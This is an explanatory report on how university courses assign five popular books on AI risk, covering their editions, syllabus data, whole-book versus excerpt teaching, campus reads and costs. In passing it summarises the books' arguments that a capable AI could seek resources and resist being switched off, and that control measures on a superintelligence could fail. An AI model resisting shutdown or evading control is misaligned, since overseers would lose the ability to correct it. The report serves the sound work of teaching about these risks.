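# Popular Books on AI Risk as University Course Texts

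## The five books and the ways a course can use them

Some university courses on artificial intelligence (AI) assign books written for the general public. Five of these books cover the dangers of very capable AI and the difficulty of making such systems do what people want: Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020), and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Teachers can assign a whole book, assign a few chapters, or make the books optional reading and teach from papers and textbooks.

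### Trade books, textbooks and papers

A trade book is a book sold to the general public through bookshops. Its readers can stop at any time, so the author usually holds their attention with a story or an argument, and there are no exercises or answer keys. The publisher's editor works on the manuscript to improve its clarity and sales as well as its accuracy. Commercial publishers do not normally require outside specialists to approve the content, though many authors ask colleagues to read drafts. A paperback edition may add an afterword, but authors seldom rewrite the chapters after publication.

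A textbook is written for teaching. Its author covers a subject in order, including the parts that don't support a particular thesis, and usually sets exercises. Publishers commonly ask people who teach the subject to comment on draft chapters, and release new editions as the field changes. A research paper presents one result or argument to other specialists. Referees chosen by a journal or conference read it before publication, although AI researchers often post papers online before review.

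Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has written both a textbook and a trade book on AI. The textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, written with Peter Norvig and first published in 1995, is used by over 1,300 universities in 118 countries, according to the author's note in Russell's trade book, *Human Compatible*. Russell recalls that the textbook's final section, "What If We Do Succeed?", points to good and bad outcomes without reaching a firm conclusion. In the preface to *Human Compatible*, he does conclude that the arrival of much greater intelligence could end human history, and he says he will explain the danger and how to avoid it.

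These categories overlap in the marketplace. Penguin Random House Higher Education's *Books that Can Help Students Learn About Artificial Intelligence* (2023) offers the company's trade titles to teachers, sorted by course subject. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, puts its own textbook next to three of the five trade books in its reading list, *Why "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" matters*. Unlike the other four, *Superintelligence* came from a university press. Such presses normally have outside scholars assess a manuscript, so it probably went through more academic review than the others.

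### The technical terms

Deep learning, the method behind almost all leading AI since the 2010s, trains many-layered neural networks on data. A neural network is a long series of simple calculations. Each layer takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. At the start the weights are random and the output is useless. The training process feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows, and its builders cannot simply read them off the weights.

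A large language model is a deep learning system that first learns to predict text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Developers then train it to follow instructions and carry out tasks, using sample answers, human ratings and exercises whose results a computer can check. They usually call the model an agent when they also let it run programs or search the web and act on the results over many steps.

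Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend. This is hard because training favours whatever the developers measured, which may not be what they meant. For example, a system that learns to sort job applications from a company's past decisions can also learn the company's old preference for men. Alignment also covers much larger worries about superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all mental abilities. Some writers expect superintelligence to come through an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and its abilities grow rapidly. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

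### The books and their editions

Bostrom was a professor of philosophy at Oxford when *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and he also has a background in physics, computational neuroscience and mathematical logic. He argues that if machines surpass humans in general intelligence, our fate will depend on them much as the gorillas' fate now depends on us, so we need to solve the problem of control before that happens. In its catalogue entry for the 2016 paperback, Oxford University Press says that explanations of new terms make the book suitable for the general reader, but it also reprints the *Sunday Telegraph*'s verdict, "A damn hard read". The paperback adds an afterword on developments in the field.

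Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Knopf published his *Life 3.0* in 2017. Johnson (2026) explains in *Review of Max Tegmark's 'Life 3.0'* that the title refers to three stages of life. In the first, evolution fixes both an organism's body and its behaviour. Humans belong to the second, because they can redesign their behaviour through learning and culture. In the third, life can redesign its body as well. Tegmark mainly argues that nobody has settled how the third stage will go, and that the public should take part in deciding. He wrote for readers with no training in the subject. A review in *The Times*, reprinted by Penguin Random House, describes him as not committed to any of the futures he sketches.

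In *Human Compatible* (Viking in the United States and Allen Lane in Britain, 2019), Russell argues that his own field has been building machines on a mistaken plan, because a machine given a fixed objective will pursue it even where the objective is wrong. He wants machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do. Russell wrote the book for a general audience but also hopes to change specialists' minds, and he includes four appendices on core technical ideas for readers who want them.

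*Human Compatible* was reissued in Britain with a new afterword on 28 September 2023, according to CHAI's *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023), a notice from Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The afterword runs to about 25 pages and covers developments since 2019. The American paperback listed by Penguin Random House dates from November 2020, so a class that orders that printing will not have the afterword.

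Christian, a writer who studied computer science, philosophy and poetry, published *The Alignment Problem* with Norton in 2020. The book is mostly history and reporting for readers outside the field. Christian (2020) argues that systems that learn from data already go wrong in ways their makers did not intend, for example in hiring and bail decisions, and that the same problem may extend to existential risks. There is no sign of a revised text of this book or of *Life 3.0*, but an instructor may want to check the copyright page of the printing the campus shop has ordered.

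Yudkowsky, who is self-taught, and Soares, a former Microsoft and Google employee, come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit of which Soares is now president. Yudkowsky founded MIRI's predecessor in 2000 to build a superintelligence, as Asterisk's *More Was Possible* recounts, and then grew alarmed at the prospect. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill every human being, so governments must stop attempts to build one. According to Hachette Book Group's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Little, Brown published the American edition on 16 September 2025. The British edition followed two days later with a milder subtitle, "The Case Against Superintelligent AI" in place of "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All". Booksellers announced a British paperback for September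 2026. Penguin's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists it at 272 pages, the same length as the hardback, and mentions no new afterword.

This last book comes with more supporting material than trade books usually have. Each chapter has a page on the authors' website. In *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that these pages answer common questions and discuss at greater length points that the book passes over. They do not intend anyone to read the supplement from end to end, and they invite readers to send in questions it has missed. MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025) adds a list of discussion questions and offers help to reading groups, possibly including copies of the book. A teacher could use all of this material, but its makers designed it for a public campaign, and the same announcement asks supporters to buy extra copies as Christmas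 gifts.

The dates of the books matter because AI changed so much between the first and the last.

| Year | Development in AI | Book or edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet, a deep learning system from the University of Toronto, wins a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin | |
| 2014 | | *Superintelligence* |
| 2016 | AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, beats the Go champion Lee Sedol | *Superintelligence*, paperback with afterword |
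| 2017 | Google researchers introduce the transformer, the network design on which large language models came to rely | *Life 3.0* |
| 2019 | | *Human Compatible* |
| 2020 | OpenAI presents GPT-3, a large language model that can pick up many tasks from a few examples | *The Alignment Problem* |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and large language models reach the general public | |
| 2023 | | *Human Compatible*, British reissue with afterword |
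| 2025 | | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| 2026 | Agents carry out long tasks, including software work that would occupy a skilled person for a day or more | |

Four of the five books came out before ChatGPT. Authors finish writing months before publication, so Tegmark could hardly have covered the transformer, and Christian had little time to consider GPT-3. A student who entered university at eighteen in autumn 2026 was about six when *Superintelligence* appeared.

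### Three ways to use a book

In a whole-book course, or a whole-book block within a longer course, students read one book from start to finish. Reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* over three weeks means about 90 pages a week. The first edition of *Superintelligence* has 328 pages, which are slower to read.

An instructor can assign the chapters relevant to one week's topic alongside other readings. Some of the books are easier to excerpt than others. Russell divides *Human Compatible* into three parts: Chapters 1 to 3 explain intelligence in humans and machines, Chapters 4 to 6 discuss the problems, including control, and Chapters 7 to 10 present his proposed solution. A seminar on the control problem could assign only the middle part, though students would miss Russell's solution.

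A campus read is one book that a college chooses for everyone, or for a whole first-year class, to read and discuss, often outside any course. There may be no lecturer to correct a dated passage and no second reading that offers objections, and some readers will never take a computing class. A book's stance, meaning how strongly it argues for one conclusion and how it treats those who disagree, presumably matters more here than in a seminar where it is one of ten readings.

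### What anyone can count

There is no reliable count of the courses that assign these five books. Claims about how teachers use them have to rest on individual syllabi, instructors' accounts of their own courses, a few classroom reports, or inference, and these are not equally trustworthy.

Open Syllabus is the closest thing to a census. It is a nonprofit that began at a policy institute associated with Columbia University and has been independent since 2019. Its software searches publicly accessible university websites for course documents, and some faculty members send in their own. Other software then looks for text that resembles citations and compares the title and author's surname with library catalogues. Open Syllabus' *Spring 2026 Update* (2026) puts the collection at 32.9 million syllabi, up from 18.9 million two and a half years earlier. Anyone can look up how many of these syllabi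 list a given title.

We could still learn little about the five books from such a number. Crawlers cannot reach syllabi that universities keep behind a login in course software such as Blackboard, as Wikipedia's *Open Syllabus Project* notes. When the collection held 21 million documents, Open Syllabus estimated that it covered around 6% of American teaching over the previous several years, and only about half of the documents contained assigned readings. The matching software agrees with human labellers a little over 90% of the time. Four countries (the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada) supply about 75% of the syllabi, according to Open Syllabus' *Dataset Documentation*, and the collection so far includes only English documents.

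If the database showed 30 recent American syllabi for one of the books, dividing by 0.06 would give an estimate of 500 courses. The estimate is sound only if syllabi on open websites resemble those behind logins, and Open Syllabus says it does not know how representative its collection is.

The counting rules also hide differences in how courses use the books. A title counts once per syllabus however often it appears, and an optional reading counts as much as a required one. A course that spends a month on *Human Compatible* therefore adds as much to the total as one that only recommends it. An online course with thousands of students counts as much as a seminar. A campus read outside any course may produce no syllabus to count.

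Syllabus counts understate recent books the most. Open Syllabus explains that 2021 is currently the year with the most syllabi in its collection, because its crawlers keep finding older documents and take years to catch up with new ones. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published in September 2025, after most autumn courses had set their reading lists. A low count for it in 2026 would therefore not be evidence that teachers had decided against it.

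Researchers can also collect syllabi by hand in a single field. *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025) looked at the main readings in a small set of computing courses. Four courses used Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a trade book about harmful algorithms. Three used *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, and two used Kush Varshney's *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. So some computing teachers do build courses around a trade book, but the most common choice in this sample was not one of the five. The numbers are so small that one instructor switching books could reorder the list, and courses on fairness are probably less likely than some others to assign Bostrom.

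## The case for assigning one whole book

Few instructors have published their reasons for assigning one of the five books in full, so we have to infer most of the case from the books themselves and the handful of courses with public reading lists. The main exception is Lens Academy, which runs online courses on the dangers of superintelligence and has explained why it built one of them around a single book.

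### What a whole book offers

Bostrom builds his main argument in *Superintelligence* over several chapters. In Chapter 4 he argues that once machines reach roughly human ability, an intelligence explosion could quickly carry them far past it. In Chapter 5 he argues that the first system to surpass human ability this way might gain enough of a lead to shape the world according to its goals. In Chapter 7 he adds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and that most goals would give it reason to acquire resources and to stop people switching it off. He doesn't put these claims together until Chapter 8, where he asks whether disaster is the default outcome.

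A student who starts at Chapter 8 finds a short summary of the earlier claims and has to judge the conclusion mostly by feel, while one who has read from the beginning can say which step looks weak and how much depends on it. If the intelligence explosion took decades, the first system would probably have rivals, and Bostrom would need a different argument for much of what follows. He offers one in Chapter 11, on worlds with many competing systems, which a student assigned only Chapter 8 would not read.

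A single book also gives the class a single vocabulary. Some researchers call a chatbot aligned if it follows instructions and avoids offence, while others reserve the word for systems that would stay safe however capable they became. Ten papers by different authors may mix these senses without warning. A book can define the term early and keep to that definition, so the class spends less time sorting out who means what. But students may come away thinking that everyone in the field uses terms the way Bostrom does, or the way Yudkowsky and Soares do.

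A trade book has to make sense to readers who have never taken a programming course and don't remember any calculus, so philosophy and computer science students can start the same one in the same week. They could not do that with most machine learning research papers. *Superintelligence* is the doubtful case, because it requires no earlier courses but does require patience with abstract argument.

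A course can teach students to follow one author's argument over 300 pages. They have to remember in the third week what the author conceded in the first, and notice when something first described as possible is later treated as certain. Any long, demanding book would give them this practice, though, so it is only a weak reason to choose one of these five.

### *Superintelligence* at Columbia in 2018

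In spring 2018 an instructor at Columbia University assigned all 15 chapters of *Superintelligence* in a course on the safety and social effects of AI. Students read Chapters 1 to 5 for 24 January, Chapters 6 to 10 for 29 January and Chapters 11 to 15 for 5 February. The class used an extra session on 31 January to continue discussing the middle chapters, which cover what a superintelligence might want and how people might control it. The chapters run to about 260 pages without the notes and index, and students had five days to read the second set.

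For the first session, the instructor assigned Bostrom along with "The singularity isn't near", a 2011 article by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, and four blog posts by the computer scientist Ed Felten titled "Why the singularity is not a singularity". The singularity is a popular name for a future moment when machine intelligence grows rapidly and changes human life beyond recognition. Felten's series began only three weeks before the class met.

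Assigning these two readings early was sensible. Allen and Felten both attack the idea of runaway progress, which Bostrom defends in the first five chapters and relies on in many later ones. Students could keep the objection in mind for the rest of the book, whereas saving the sceptics for the end would have delayed it by ten chapters. On 31 January students also read a piece by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson on how policymakers should approach AI, and the 2016 report of AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford.

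After Bostrom, the course moved to nearer-term problems and twice more assigned most or all of a book. Students spent three sessions on Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, which is about how automated decisions affect poor Americans. Alongside its third and fourth chapters, they read a research paper and a magazine article on software that helps screen reports of child maltreatment, the kind of system Eubanks criticises. In April they read *Moral Machines*, by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, on whether engineers can build ethical judgement into robots. They read only two chapters of Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots*, which is about automation and jobs.

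Six weeks after finishing *Superintelligence*, the class reached technical work on AI safety. One paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" by Dario Amodei and colleagues, describes ways machine learning systems could cause accidents. Another expresses mathematically the idea that a machine should learn what a person wants by watching and interacting with that person. Students who had read Bostrom would at least have known why people worried about these problems, though there is no record of whether the book helped them with the mathematics.

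The syllabus gave no reasons for assigning all of *Superintelligence*, which was then only four years old, so any account of the instructor's motive is a guess. Its early place in the course suggests that it was meant to raise the largest question first and give the class something to argue about. The book took up four of about 28 class meetings. The course therefore supports the fairly modest claim that students can read one of these books whole in under two weeks and still have most of a semester for papers, other books and guest speakers.

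### Lens Academy's course on the 2025 book

In 2026 Lens Academy, which is not a university and offers no degree credit, announced a six-week introductory course on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The course is open to everyone. Participants read the book, answer questions online, discuss the material one to one with an AI tutor, and end each week with a facilitated group meeting.

Lens Academy's announcement, *If Everyone Reads It, Nobody Dies*, explains why the organisers chose this book. When they built an earlier course, they found very few clear introductory sources for most of what they wanted to teach, and the best were often chapters of this book. They also believe the book works on newcomers. As evidence, they cite a trial book club that one of them ran, which they call a "remarkable subjective success", and several people who named the book when they applied for advice from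 AI Safety Quest, a group that helps people enter the field.

The first of these reasons could equally justify assigning chapters. If the book contains the clearest explanation of six topics, a teacher can assign those six chapters and use other texts for the rest. The evidence about newcomers is also thin, because people who join a book club on AI risk or ask for advice about working on it have already shown an interest, and the organisers do not report how many readers put the book down unconvinced.

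The organisers give a more interesting explanation of why specialists seem to like the book less than beginners do. Yudkowsky and Soares present the whole case and use parables and analogies to make each step feel natural, but in the organisers' view they don't explain the evidence for the steps in much depth. Beginners get an overview that they can't easily find elsewhere, while people who already know the argument, and know that many researchers reject it, learn little from another parable. One reader who works in the field replied that they liked the book, and another commenter suggested the narrower claim that the book does little to persuade insiders who think catastrophe is unlikely.

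This explanation supports using the book with first-year students, who need the overview. But it also means that someone has to supply the missing evidence, because students reading on their own probably won't look for it. Yudkowsky and Soares provide a good deal of it online, and each chapter of the printed book ends with a QR code leading to the supplement, according to East Carolina University's library catalogue. The organisers of the course suspect that very few readers follow these links, especially if they disagree with the book, so they put extra material into the weekly lessons.

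They hope that if enough readers accept the argument, the public will demand a worldwide pause in the development of superintelligence. A university teacher could use the same course format without sharing this aim, though whether a book written to persuade belongs on a syllabus is a separate dispute.

In *Reflections on Lens Academy*, a participant in the six-week course recalls expecting a single book to feel restrictive in such a broad field and finding the opposite. The participant says the book gave the course "a clear intellectual backbone" and let each week's discussion build on earlier chapters, whereas a mixed reading list would have kept switching perspectives. This person had already tried the alternative, having learned about AI safety from scattered books, papers and forum posts.

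According to the participant, everyone wrote down all they could remember of each chapter before looking back at the text. They then answered questions about what had confused them, which claims they doubted and what assumptions they had noticed, and only afterwards explained or assessed the arguments. Each person also had a partner who checked every week that they had done the reading. The participant says that knowing about the recall exercise changed how they read, because following the text passively was no longer enough.

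It is hard to tell how much credit the book deserves. The participant was most impressed by the design of the course, and another person who took it commented under the announcement that the book was only the "table stakes" and that the real value was in the discussion questions, the tutor and the small groups. A course built on papers could use the same exercises. The first participant already believed AI safety was important before joining, so this account doesn't show how the book affects someone who has never thought about the subject.

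Lens Academy's founder replied to the participant that the organisation's other courses use dozens of separate readings, and that it has been "pretty happy" with the experiment so far. The founder called the book an imperfect but relatively compelling introduction. The course will probably add some other readings, especially on who works in the field and what a participant could do next.

### Campus reads

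Campus reads take the idea of assigning one whole book furthest. Phi Beta Kappa's *What First-Years Read in 2025* (2025) explains that many colleges choose a common book to build a community around the free exchange of ideas and to look at current problems from several disciplines. A book on AI risk seems to fit that purpose well, but colleges hardly ever choose one of the five.

Penguin Random House compiles yearly lists of American campus reads from public sources, including books from competing publishers. The lists covered 351 programmes (Penguin Random House, 2023), 340 (Penguin Random House, 2024) and 291 (Penguin Random House, 2025). None of the five books appears in these 982 entries, many of which are from the same colleges in successive years.

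| Academic year | Programmes | Programmes choosing one of the five | Some other books on AI and algorithms that programmes chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 351 | 0 | *Weapons of Math Destruction*; *Algorithms to Live By*; *System Error* |
| 2024–25 | 340 | 0 | *Unmasking AI*; *The Worlds I See*; *The Coming Wave*; *AI 2041* |
| 2025–26 | 291 | 0 | *AI Snake Oil*; *The Coming Wave*; *Code Dependent*; *Co-Intelligence* |

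The closest any programme came was in 2023–24, when the honors college at Towson University picked *Algorithms to Live By*, Christian's earlier book with Tom Griffiths about using ideas from computer science in everyday decisions. In the 2025–26 list, about eight programmes, or under 3%, chose a book on AI or offered one as an option, not counting novels and books on social media. Most programmes prefer memoirs, novels and books on social questions, and the AI books that are picked tend to be about a scientist's life, present harms or practical use.

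These lists miss some campus reads. The 2025–26 list omits Bowdoin College in Maine, which had chosen *The Alignment Problem*. According to Bowdoin College's *Student conversation with Brian Christian, author of "The Alignment Problem"* (2025), the college's Hastings Initiative for AI and Humanity made it a community book read. Christian visited campus on 6 October 2025, spending an hour with students in the afternoon and giving a public lecture in the evening. Eric Chown, a professor of digital and computational studies, moderated the student session, and the sociology and computer science departments co-hosted it.

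Bowdoin's announcement praises the book as nuanced and quotes a recommendation from the *New York Times*, but it does not explain what the organisers hoped students would learn from it. They may have chosen it partly because Christian reports on many researchers with different worries, which suits readers from sociology as well as computer science, and because a living author can visit and answer questions about passages that have become outdated since 2020. The event page showed 18 people registered for the student conversation. This is weak evidence of how many read the book, since people could attend the lecture or read at home, but choosing a book for a community doesn't ensure that the community reads it.

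Elon University's *Common Reading at Elon* may help explain why the five are so rare. Elon's committee says it chose its book for 2026–27, Hanif Abdurraqib's essays on basketball, partly because new students can easily read it by themselves over the summer and then discuss it from a variety of perspectives. *Superintelligence* is plainly too difficult for that kind of summer reading. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is short and readable enough, but a committee might worry that it would limit discussion, since its authors want readers to reach one conclusion. This is an inference from one college's criteria, and no committee has explained why it turned any of the five down.

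Timing is a simpler explanation for the 2025 book. Kansas State University's *Selection Process* describes a committee that invites nominations in spring, looks at sample copies in summer, cuts the list to three in autumn and announces the winner the following spring, for students who arrive months later. On that calendar, a book published in September 2025 could not have been a campus read for 2025–26 and would have missed the nominations for 2026–27, so its first realistic chance is 2027–28.

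Students may never discuss a campus read with a teacher. Saint Michael's College in Vermont has dealt with this weakness by assigning the book in a required seminar. Holt (2026), in *St. Mike's first-year students start reflecting on AI in their first semesters*, reports that all first-years received *AI Snake Oil*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, as the seminar's common text. Narayanan visited in the autumn. Princeton University Press' *Suggestions for Using AI Snake Oil in a College Seminar* calls the book an ideal common read, but proposes only the introduction and first chapter for orientation programmes, and Chapters 2 to 5 for seminars on ethics or policy.

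### Other courses built on trade books

No known public university syllabus assigns all of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This is weak evidence that no course does, because many syllabi are behind logins and teachers have had only two full semesters to use the book. Library catalogues offer hints at best. LASALLE College of the Arts in Singapore keeps its printed copy in a collection for a master's programme in arts and cultural leadership, which may mean someone there teaches from it, or only that someone asked the library to buy it.

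Some teachers quickly took up other trade books of 2025. California State University's reserve list *ENGL 102/103* shows that by March 2026 the library at Cal Poly Humboldt had set aside two of them for a first-year writing course: *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's account of OpenAI, and *The AI Con*, by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna. The list does not show how much of each book students had to read, but it does show that a teacher can get a new book into a course within a year, without waiting for a committee.

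*Designing a general education course on the societal impacts of artificial intelligence* (Rollins, 2019), an honors thesis at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga, gives the fullest explanation of how to build a course around trade books. Rollins designed a 15-week course for students in any subject. The university already had a technical AI course and another on ethical and social issues in computing, but in practice only computer science majors could take the second, and Rollins wanted to reach everyone else.

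The required books were Jerry Kaplan's *Humans Need Not Apply*, on work and wealth, George Zarkadakis's *In Our Own Image*, on the history and future of AI, and two works of fiction, *Frankenstein* and *I, Robot*. None of the five was required, though *Superintelligence* and *Life 3.0* had both come out before Rollins defended the thesis in April 2018. Kaplan's was the main book for the first half of the course, but students would read about 160 of its roughly 200 pages out of order, between the second week and the sixth, as the course moved from jobs to education to law.

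On its form for proposing honors courses, Chattanooga tells applicants to emphasise primary sources, "not textbook learning". An original book by one author satisfies such a rule more easily than a textbook, which may be a practical reason why honors and general education programmes turn to trade books, though Rollins does not give it as a reason for choosing Kaplan. To check that students did the reading, Rollins planned a quiz of five multiple-choice questions at the start of most classes, with the ten best scores counting for 10% of the grade. In 2026, a student can get a passable summary of a well-known book from a chatbot in seconds, so such a quiz would catch fewer students who skipped the reading. The recall exercises at Lens Academy would be just as easy to fake at home. A teacher who wants students to practise reading long texts now probably has to check that they did so through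 discussion in class.

### Price and access

If a course assigns one trade book, each student has only one book to buy. In summer 2026 the University of Lancashire's online shop sold the hardback of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for £17.60, reduced from £22, and the e-book for £21.99. The September paperback should have lowered the price. A course like Columbia's, which assigns all or most of three books and part of a fourth, would cost each student about £70 if every book were £17.60.

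Students do not always have to pay. The Lancashire shop advises them to look in the university library before spending money on textbooks, and LASALLE's library offers the 2025 book as an e-book to anyone with a login. One printed copy is of little use to 30 students who need the same chapter in the same week, and publishers often limit how many readers can open a library e-book at once, so an instructor should check the licence before relying on it. Penguin Random House says in its college catalogue, *First-Year & Common Reading 2026* (2025), that its titles are now eligible for "Inclusive Access", in which a college adds the cost of digital course materials to each student's bill and provides them by the first day of class. Everyone then has the book on time, but students who would have borrowed it or bought it second-hand may pay more unless they opt out.

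Papers and articles are usually cheaper than books. The Columbia instructor put several articles on the university's course website, where students could read them for free. In spring 2026, a writing course at Howard University used both books and articles. Its reading list, *Course Texts*, includes two trade books, Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* and Jenny Odell's *How to Do Nothing*, and free links to company documents, research papers and essays on AI.

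Copyright also limits how a teacher can present a whole book. Lens Academy could not put the text of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on its own platform, so participants had to switch between the book and the site where they answered questions and used the tutor. One participant had praised the platform for keeping everything in one place, so the founder asked whether the switching had been a nuisance. Open-access papers would have avoided this problem.

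## The case for assigning selected chapters

An instructor who assigns selected chapters can use a book's strong parts and leave out the weak ones. Students can read Bostrom on how machines might come to exceed human intelligence, read a sceptic's reply in the same week, and skip the pages that describe the AI of 2014 as current. A course can also assign one book in full and only parts of another. The Columbia University instructor who assigned all of *Superintelligence* used only Chapters 2 and 8 of Ford's *Rise of the Robots*.

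A trade book has no exercises, but a teacher can write them more easily for 50 pages than for 300. *SCIE300 Reading Assignment 4 (RA4)*, a 75-point worksheet from a 2018 science course, covers the opening chapters of *Superintelligence*. Students had to explain what Bostrom means by an "AI winter" (a period when interest and funding collapse), quote his definition of superintelligence, and summarise in one sentence each path he thinks could lead to it. Most of these questions only check that students did the reading, though the last requires them to tell several similar ideas apart.

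### Queens College, autumn 2023

The most detailed public example is "Philosophy and The Challenge of the Future," a course at Queens College, City University of New York. In *I designed an AI safety course (for a philosophy department)*, its instructor explains that students, whose majors ranged from computer science to psychology, would arrive with no idea how AI works and not necessarily much philosophy. The instructor also couldn't assume they had heard of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supported much of the research on AI risk.

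The instructor used two of the five books, in four separate weeks.

| Week | Topic | Excerpt | Read beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foundations of AI | *Superintelligence*, pages 1–16 | The first 27 pages of Russell and Norvig's textbook |
| 5 | What the risks are | *Human Compatible*, pages 140–152 | A classification of risks from language models; an essay on AI and "normal accidents", the kind that complex systems make almost inevitable |
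| 6 | From intelligence to superintelligence | *Superintelligence*, "Paths to Superintelligence" | A collection of definitions of intelligence; an early paper by Yudkowsky on AI and global risk |
| 12 | Moral challenges of high-risk technologies | *Human Compatible*, "Misuses of AI" | "Risk and Responsibility", from Sheila Jasanoff's *The Ethics of Invention* |

These excerpts come to fewer than 100 pages over a 15-week course. In the first, which is mostly history, Bostrom covers the long-run growth of the world economy and then AI research. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, by the organiser of an online group that worked through the book, calls these two subjects excellent background for thinking about economic change caused by AI. The assignment stops before the expert forecasts at the end of the chapter, which were about ten years old by 2023.

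The instructor used other material to cover newer systems, so the course didn't rely on Bostrom's 2014 book to explain them. In week 2 students read three chapters of *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, Janelle Shane's light-hearted trade book on machine learning, and watched a video on neural networks. In week 3 they read a few more pages of the textbook and watched videos on ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion, both released after Bostrom's book.

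The instructor also assigned Russell's chapters out of order. The week 5 reading ran from the end of Chapter 5, on why a machine might resist attempts to switch it off, into Chapter 6, where Russell starts to answer sceptics. Students read Chapter 4, "Misuses of AI", which is about deliberate harm, seven weeks later in a unit on ethics. For Bostrom's claim that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, the class read his earlier paper "The Superintelligent Will", which covers much of the same material as Chapter 7 of his book. An instructor who assigns excerpts can replace a chapter with a paper whenever the paper suits the course better.

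When the instructor shared the syllabus online, one reader asked how far the course would acknowledge that some people vigorously disagree with its position. The reader expected to agree with the instructor at least 80% of the time, but argued that students should be able to tell uncontroversial facts from the instructor's best guesses and from views that other faculty might think crazy. Nearly all the required reading seemed to come from people with the same outlook.

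Other readers suggested additions. One proposed articles by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who dismisses fears of extinction. Another recommended "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", by the philosopher David Thorstad, for the week on the intelligence explosion. A third was reluctant to spend class time on weak criticism just because its authors were influential, and preferred to look for the best arguments on every side.

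The syllabus includes some disagreement. Students read Daniel Dennett against David Chalmers on whether AI consciousness is even the right question, and Jasanoff comes from a different tradition. But on whether superintelligence threatens humanity, they read Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Soares, Toby Ord and Stuart Armstrong, all of whom worked at MIRI or Bostrom's institute in Oxford. A list of 30 short readings can look more varied than it is. Assigning excerpts makes room for opposing views, but the instructor still has to include them.

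### Virginia, 2018 and 2026

In autumn 2018 the computer scientist David Evans taught a seminar at the University of Virginia for up to 15 students from any department. In *How will Artificial Intelligence change Humanity?*, Evans (2018) named two main books for the first part of the course, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yuval Noah Harari's history *Sapiens*, and listed *Life 3.0* as a possibility for the second. According to the University of Virginia's *Schedule*, the class read all of *Sapiens* over four meetings, then Chapters 1 to 4 of *Superintelligence* for the next. In his earlier course proposal, the University of Virginia's *Pavilion Seminar*, Evans had listed only selected chapters of *Sapiens* and not mentioned Bostrom.

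Evans wanted students to read philosophers, computer scientists, economists, novelists and anthropologists, which left little room for a second long book. He also asked students to record how long the reading took. In the University of Virginia's *Week 1* (2018), he told them he preferred reading less but more thoughtfully to "reading too much too quickly". A teacher could use the same principle to justify assigning one whole book, if the class had enough weeks.

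The University of Virginia's *Week 7* assigns Chapter 9 of *Superintelligence*, two weeks after students read the first four chapters, and asks them to relate it to a 2016 *Wired* interview with Barack Obama. In the interview, Obama jokes that somebody just needs to stay close to the power cord and pull it out when a machine is about to take over. Bostrom's chapter goes through ways of limiting what a superintelligence can do, or shaping its goals, and explains how each could fail. The pairing works because many students will already have thought of pulling the power cord, and Bostrom gives them a detailed reply in one chapter.

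The schedule lists no reading from Chapters 5 to 8, although Evans also posted assignments week by week. Those chapters contain most of Bostrom's case that a superintelligence would be dangerous. A student who went straight from Chapter 4 to Chapter 9 would study methods of control without having read why ordinary precautions might not be enough.

In spring 2026 Evans taught a new course on AI and humanity, this time for students who had already studied some computing. In *Syllabus*, Evans writes that much has changed in AI since the 2018 seminar, "although not so much about humans", and again promises to keep the reading fairly light. The *readings for week 7*, for the last week of February, had one required item, a long essay that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had published in January, more recently than any trade book could have been. The class announcements collected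 under *Schedule for Final Presentations* also include a 1955 article by mathematician John von Neumann, so Evans was not choosing readings only because they were new.

### Excerpts from the 2025 book

Teachers have also begun to assign parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One instructor in a discussion among philosophers, Daily Nous' *AI & Philosophy Readings for Undergraduate Courses*, lists the introduction to Chapter 6 for an upper-level seminar in ethics and social epistemology, the study of how people gain knowledge from one another. If this means everything from the introduction through Chapter 6, it is a good place to stop, because a philosophy class can examine the main argument without the fictional story that follows. By then Yudkowsky and Soares have argued that AI systems will end up with aims nobody chose and that humans would lose a conflict with a superintelligence.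 In the next three chapters they tell a story of how extinction might happen, and much of the rest is about what people should do about the danger.

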